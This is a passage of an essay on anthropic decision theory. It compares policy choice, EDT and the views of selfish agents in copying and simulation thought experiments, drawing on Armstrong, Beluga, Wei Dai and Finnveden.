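Suppose the woman at the button chooses her policy a day early, when no copies exist and she knows exactly who she is. If her concern is fixed on that woman, the values are:

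- Sim: $10
- Not sim: $9

So she adopts the policy of pressing "sim". The thousand copies will follow it too and get $2 each, but she doesn't count their money. An egoist who waits until she is at the buttons and then follows EDT values "sim" at only $2.01, because by then she is almost certain to be a copy. A day earlier, she knows she is the original. Fixing the policy in advance also gives a stable answer in the variant where CDT had none, in which copies earn $1 for "sim" and $2 for "not sim", while the original still receives $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim".

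Which policy she chooses depends on whose payoffs she cares about. If she cares equally about everyone who will remember being her, and wants their average payoff to be high, she compares $2.01 with $9 and adopts the opposite policy. Choosing early removes her doubt about who she is when she chooses, but she still has to decide which of the later subjects she is choosing for.

In the one-way transfer, the value of a policy on which both subjects pay depends entirely on who is choosing it:

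| Who chooses the policy | Value of both paying | Value of both refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows she will be the real subject | 9 | 0 |
| Someone with an even chance of being either | 4 | 0 |
| Someone who knows she will be the simulated subject | −1 | 0 |

Someone with an even chance of being either person endorses the payment and assigns it the same value as EDT does. This agreement is not independent support for EDT. Critics object that EDT merges the interests of two people who each care only about themselves, and someone who chooses a policy when she might turn out to be either of them has merged those interests before she calculates anything.

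If the two women had really drawn lots for the roles, the merging would be harmless. Each would have faced an actual chance of 1/2, and agreeing to pay would be like buying insurance. Without a lottery, the 1/2 again comes from the indifference principle, just applied at an earlier time. Anyone who rejected 1/2 as a credence has the same reasons to reject it here.

The policy view can also demand more than EDT does. Suppose each subject will find out who she is before she decides. Under EDT both then refuse. But a policy can give separate instructions for the two situations, and from the even-chance standpoint the best one has the simulated subject pay and the real subject keep her money:

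1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−1) = 4.5

Strict updateless choice therefore has the simulated subject pay even when she knows she will get nothing for it. Linkings don't lead to this result. If both subjects know their roles and believe they will choose alike, the real one pays because she expects to gain 9, and the simulated one refuses because she expects to lose 1. Their choices differ, so the belief isn't self-confirming and neither has reason to accept it.

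### A subject with no "before"

The simulated subject can also object that she was never in the earlier position. If the computer created her a moment ago, we can't ask what she would have agreed to yesterday. Armstrong himself mentions the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing your place in society, but doubts that it can extend to not knowing whether you exist.

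In the forum post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga argues that if a person's existence depends on the coin, it is meaningless to ask what she should have committed to before the toss. One could instead imagine a benevolent creator who programs the people with a price for the coupon. That works for utilitarians, because they all share a goal that the creator can adopt. Selfish people have different goals, so the creator can't adopt them all at once.

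Beluga therefore puts a gnome in each of the two cells before the toss. If a person appears in his cell, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her. Each cell is certain to receive a person after tails but has only an even chance after heads. A gnome who sees a person should therefore give tails a probability of 2/3 by ordinary updating, and he advises a selfish person to pay up to 2/3 of the prize. This contradicts Armstrong's answer of 1/2 for the psychologically selfish.

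The gnomes have to be used with care. A gnome with a total utilitarian in his cell might add up both people's gains after tails and recommend

1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x)

which is positive up to 4/5, although the utilitarian should stop at 2/3. One commenter traced the mistake to the gnome in the empty cell. A gnome who acquires his goals only on seeing a person is indifferent to losses in the other cell when his own is empty, whereas a total utilitarian would mind them. His advice is reliable only if his goals match hers in every world that the decision affects. For a physically selfish person they do, because she doesn't value a world without her either.

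That answers the question for one kind of egoist. The other kind can say that after heads there is one person with her mind, and that she sees no difference between being that person and being replaced by an exact duplicate. Beluga's argument shows only that this egoist's goals differ from the gnome's, not that she is mistaken.

Neither kind of egoist gets far with the button case until she puts a value on not existing. The same commenter pointed out that this value matters whenever an agent can affect whether she exists. With the coupon she can't, so it makes no difference. As an illustration, put 1,001 gnomes in 1,001 cells and place the original in one of them at random. The copies fill the other cells if she presses "sim", and otherwise those cells stay empty. If an empty cell is worth C dollars to its gnome, the values are:

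- Sim: (10 + 1,000 × 2)/1,001 ≈ 2.01
- Not sim: (9 + 1,000 × C)/1,001

If C is zero, "not sim" is worth less than a cent, and every gnome advises pressing "sim". They recommend "not sim" only if C is above $2.001. An egoist who follows EDT doesn't need a value for C, because she takes her own existence for granted and averages over the subjects who exist. A policy chooser who stands outside all the possible worlds does need one, and selfishness as people ordinarily understand it doesn't determine what it should be.

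### Which copy is "me"?

One response to Beluga's argument is that calling an agent "selfish" only partly specifies her preferences. This description determines what she wants when she has a single future, but not once there are copies of her. Physical and psychological selfishness extend it to copies in different ways, and each is consistent, so on this view it is pointless to argue about which is real selfishness.

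Critics answered that an agent still has to know how to value a world with several people in it who could each be "me". He might add their payoffs or average them, and either seems to count as "selfish", since he would stop caring about the others once he knew which one he was. Suppose the two possible people are Jack and Roger. An agent who averages and doesn't know which one he is will pay up to £0.50 for the coupon. If he learned that he was Jack, he would disregard the world where only Roger exists and pay up to £0.67, and the same holds if he learned that he was Roger. Averaging therefore has the odd result that he refuses the coupon at £0.55 while knowing that he would want it at that price as soon as he learned his name, whichever name it was.

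The reply was that this person's values over worlds are inconsistent. He gives full value to the world with Roger alone until he learns his name, and then gives it none. An egoist who is consistently psychological still values that world after learning that he is Jack, and he stays at £0.50 throughout.

Even he can make losing trades if he learns which room he is in. Suppose the person created after heads is always in Room 1, and the two created after tails are in Rooms 1 and 2. Before learning his room, he values the coupon at £0.50. If he learns that he is in Room 2, the coin must have landed tails and the coupon is worth £1. If he learns that he is in Room 1, both outcomes remain possible, and he still values the coupon at £0.50 because he weighs them by the coin's probabilities. So he would sell a coupon for £0.50 before learning his room, then buy it back for £0.50 in Room 1 or for,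 say, £0.90 in Room 2, which can lose him money but can't gain him any.

Armstrong holds that the principle of consistency over time does not apply to selfish agents, because learning where they are changes what they want as well as what they know. A selfish person who is told that he is in Room 1 now cares about the man in Room 1. This explains the trades, but it creates a serious problem for the policy view. If an egoist's preferences change when he learns his location, he no longer has a selfish reason to follow the policy he preferred before he learned it.

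A related attempt to fit selfishness into policy choice used two betting problems in which candy bars were the only thing of value. Averaging over copies undervalued the prize in one problem, and adding overvalued it in the other, so no single way of combining payoffs maximized a selfish agent's expected candy in both. Its defender concluded that an egoist sometimes needs self-locating credences to work out what a policy is worth to her. Similarly, someone who wants only a high average among the living might feed one of her copies to alligators if it made the others better off. An egoist would object because she might be that copy. The average she wants includes the dead copy.

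If the defender is right, the policy view moves an egoist's self-locating credence into the utilities rather than eliminating it. An impartial agent can do without that credence.

### Would an egoist stay an egoist?

Wei Dai approaches the problem from the design of agents in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to build a selfish one:

- Make its utility depend on what it perceives.
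- Write a detailed description of the agent into its goals when it is created, and never change them.
- Let it begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Agents of the first and last kinds would want to rewrite themselves. In the comments, Dai describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, she wants that copy to choose the 2 units. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up as either copy, that choice is worth an expected 1 unit to her, and the alternative is worth 1/2. But if the copy is still the same kind of egoist, it will take the 1 unit for itself, so she would prefer to become some other kind of agent first.

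An agent with a fixed description of itself doesn't have this problem, but Dai points out that humans aren't born with one. A commenter replied that a brain needs only a pointer to its owner, much as a file position stored in a computer's memory refers to whatever is on that machine's disk. This explains ordinary selfishness well but doesn't help with copying, because the copy inherits the pointer, which then refers to the copy.

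Dai sees two ways someone could make her selfish values consistent if they have been shifting with her observations. She could keep them from changing any further, or she could decide that the shifts were mistakes and return to earlier values. If she returns to the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish at all. Dai doesn't know which option is right, or whether she should keep her inconsistent values.

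Both repairs lead to the same choices in the test cases. If the woman at the button freezes her concern for herself before the computer copies her, the copies inherit a concern for *her*, and they all press "sim" so that she gets $10. If she rewinds until she cares equally about everyone and adds up their welfare, she presses "sim" because the total is then $2,010. In the transfer, a simulated subject copied from the real one pays in either case. So neither repair supports EDT's advice to press "not sim". Both support the simulated subject's sacrifice, but only by giving her a reason, which an egoist lacks, to care about the real subject.

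### What an evidentialist would turn herself into

Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that an evidentialist who could rewrite her own decision rule would generally become something other than a policy chooser. Her successor would benefit the agents with whom she was correlated when she rewrote herself, but would ignore its own correlations. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study the broader question of when agents preserve their own properties over time, and sketch basic results for several versions of UDT.

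His example has Alice and Bob each install a successor. The successors will then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can install a program that always refuses, or an updateless evidentialist that will almost certainly act as Bob's does if Bob installs one too. She gives that a probability of 1/2. The updateless program would pay, because it values paying at 1/2 × 10 − 1 = $4 and refusing at about nothing. But Alice believes that her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob installs or what it does. For her, the values are:

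- Install the updateless program: 1/2 × 10 − 1 = $4
- Install the refuser: 1/2 × 10 = $5

She installs the refuser. The programs' choices are correlated, but hers and Bob's aren't, and she is the one deciding.

The argument assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other's choice. If Bob could see which program she had installed, she might do much better with the updateless one. Finnveden only suspects that the result generalises.

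The timing of the correlation therefore matters. Suppose two egoists will take part in the one-way transfer, neither knows which role she will have, and each can fix her rule today. If their choices of rule are correlated, each adopts a rule of making the transfer, and on Finnveden's account she should still follow it even if the two are no longer correlated later. If their choices of rule are independent, each adopts a rule of refusing, even though the two subjects who later follow those rules may be perfect copies.

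Finnveden adds a refinement for cases where the evidence runs only one way. Alice's act is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, but not the reverse. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, and acting makes the next person's corresponding act 50 percentage points more likely. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If she sends it to Carol, that is evidence that Bob sends money to her:

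0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50

So Alice benefits whoever can treat their own act as evidence about what she does. A successor would therefore want to find out who could do this when Alice created it, provided the evidence was easy enough to get. It wouldn't include Alice's actual choice in that evidence, because once her choice is known, nobody's act is further evidence about it.

An evidentialist who rewrites herself therefore keeps the priorities she had at that moment, rather than reasoning as if she could have been anyone.

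An agent can come closer to that standpoint without rewriting anything. Treutlein says that people who may be in a predictor's simulation take an impartial stance, which also makes their reasoning "more updateless". They resemble policy choosers only while they are uncertain, because an evidentialist in the transfer stops paying once she learns that she is simulated, whereas a policy chooser keeps paying.
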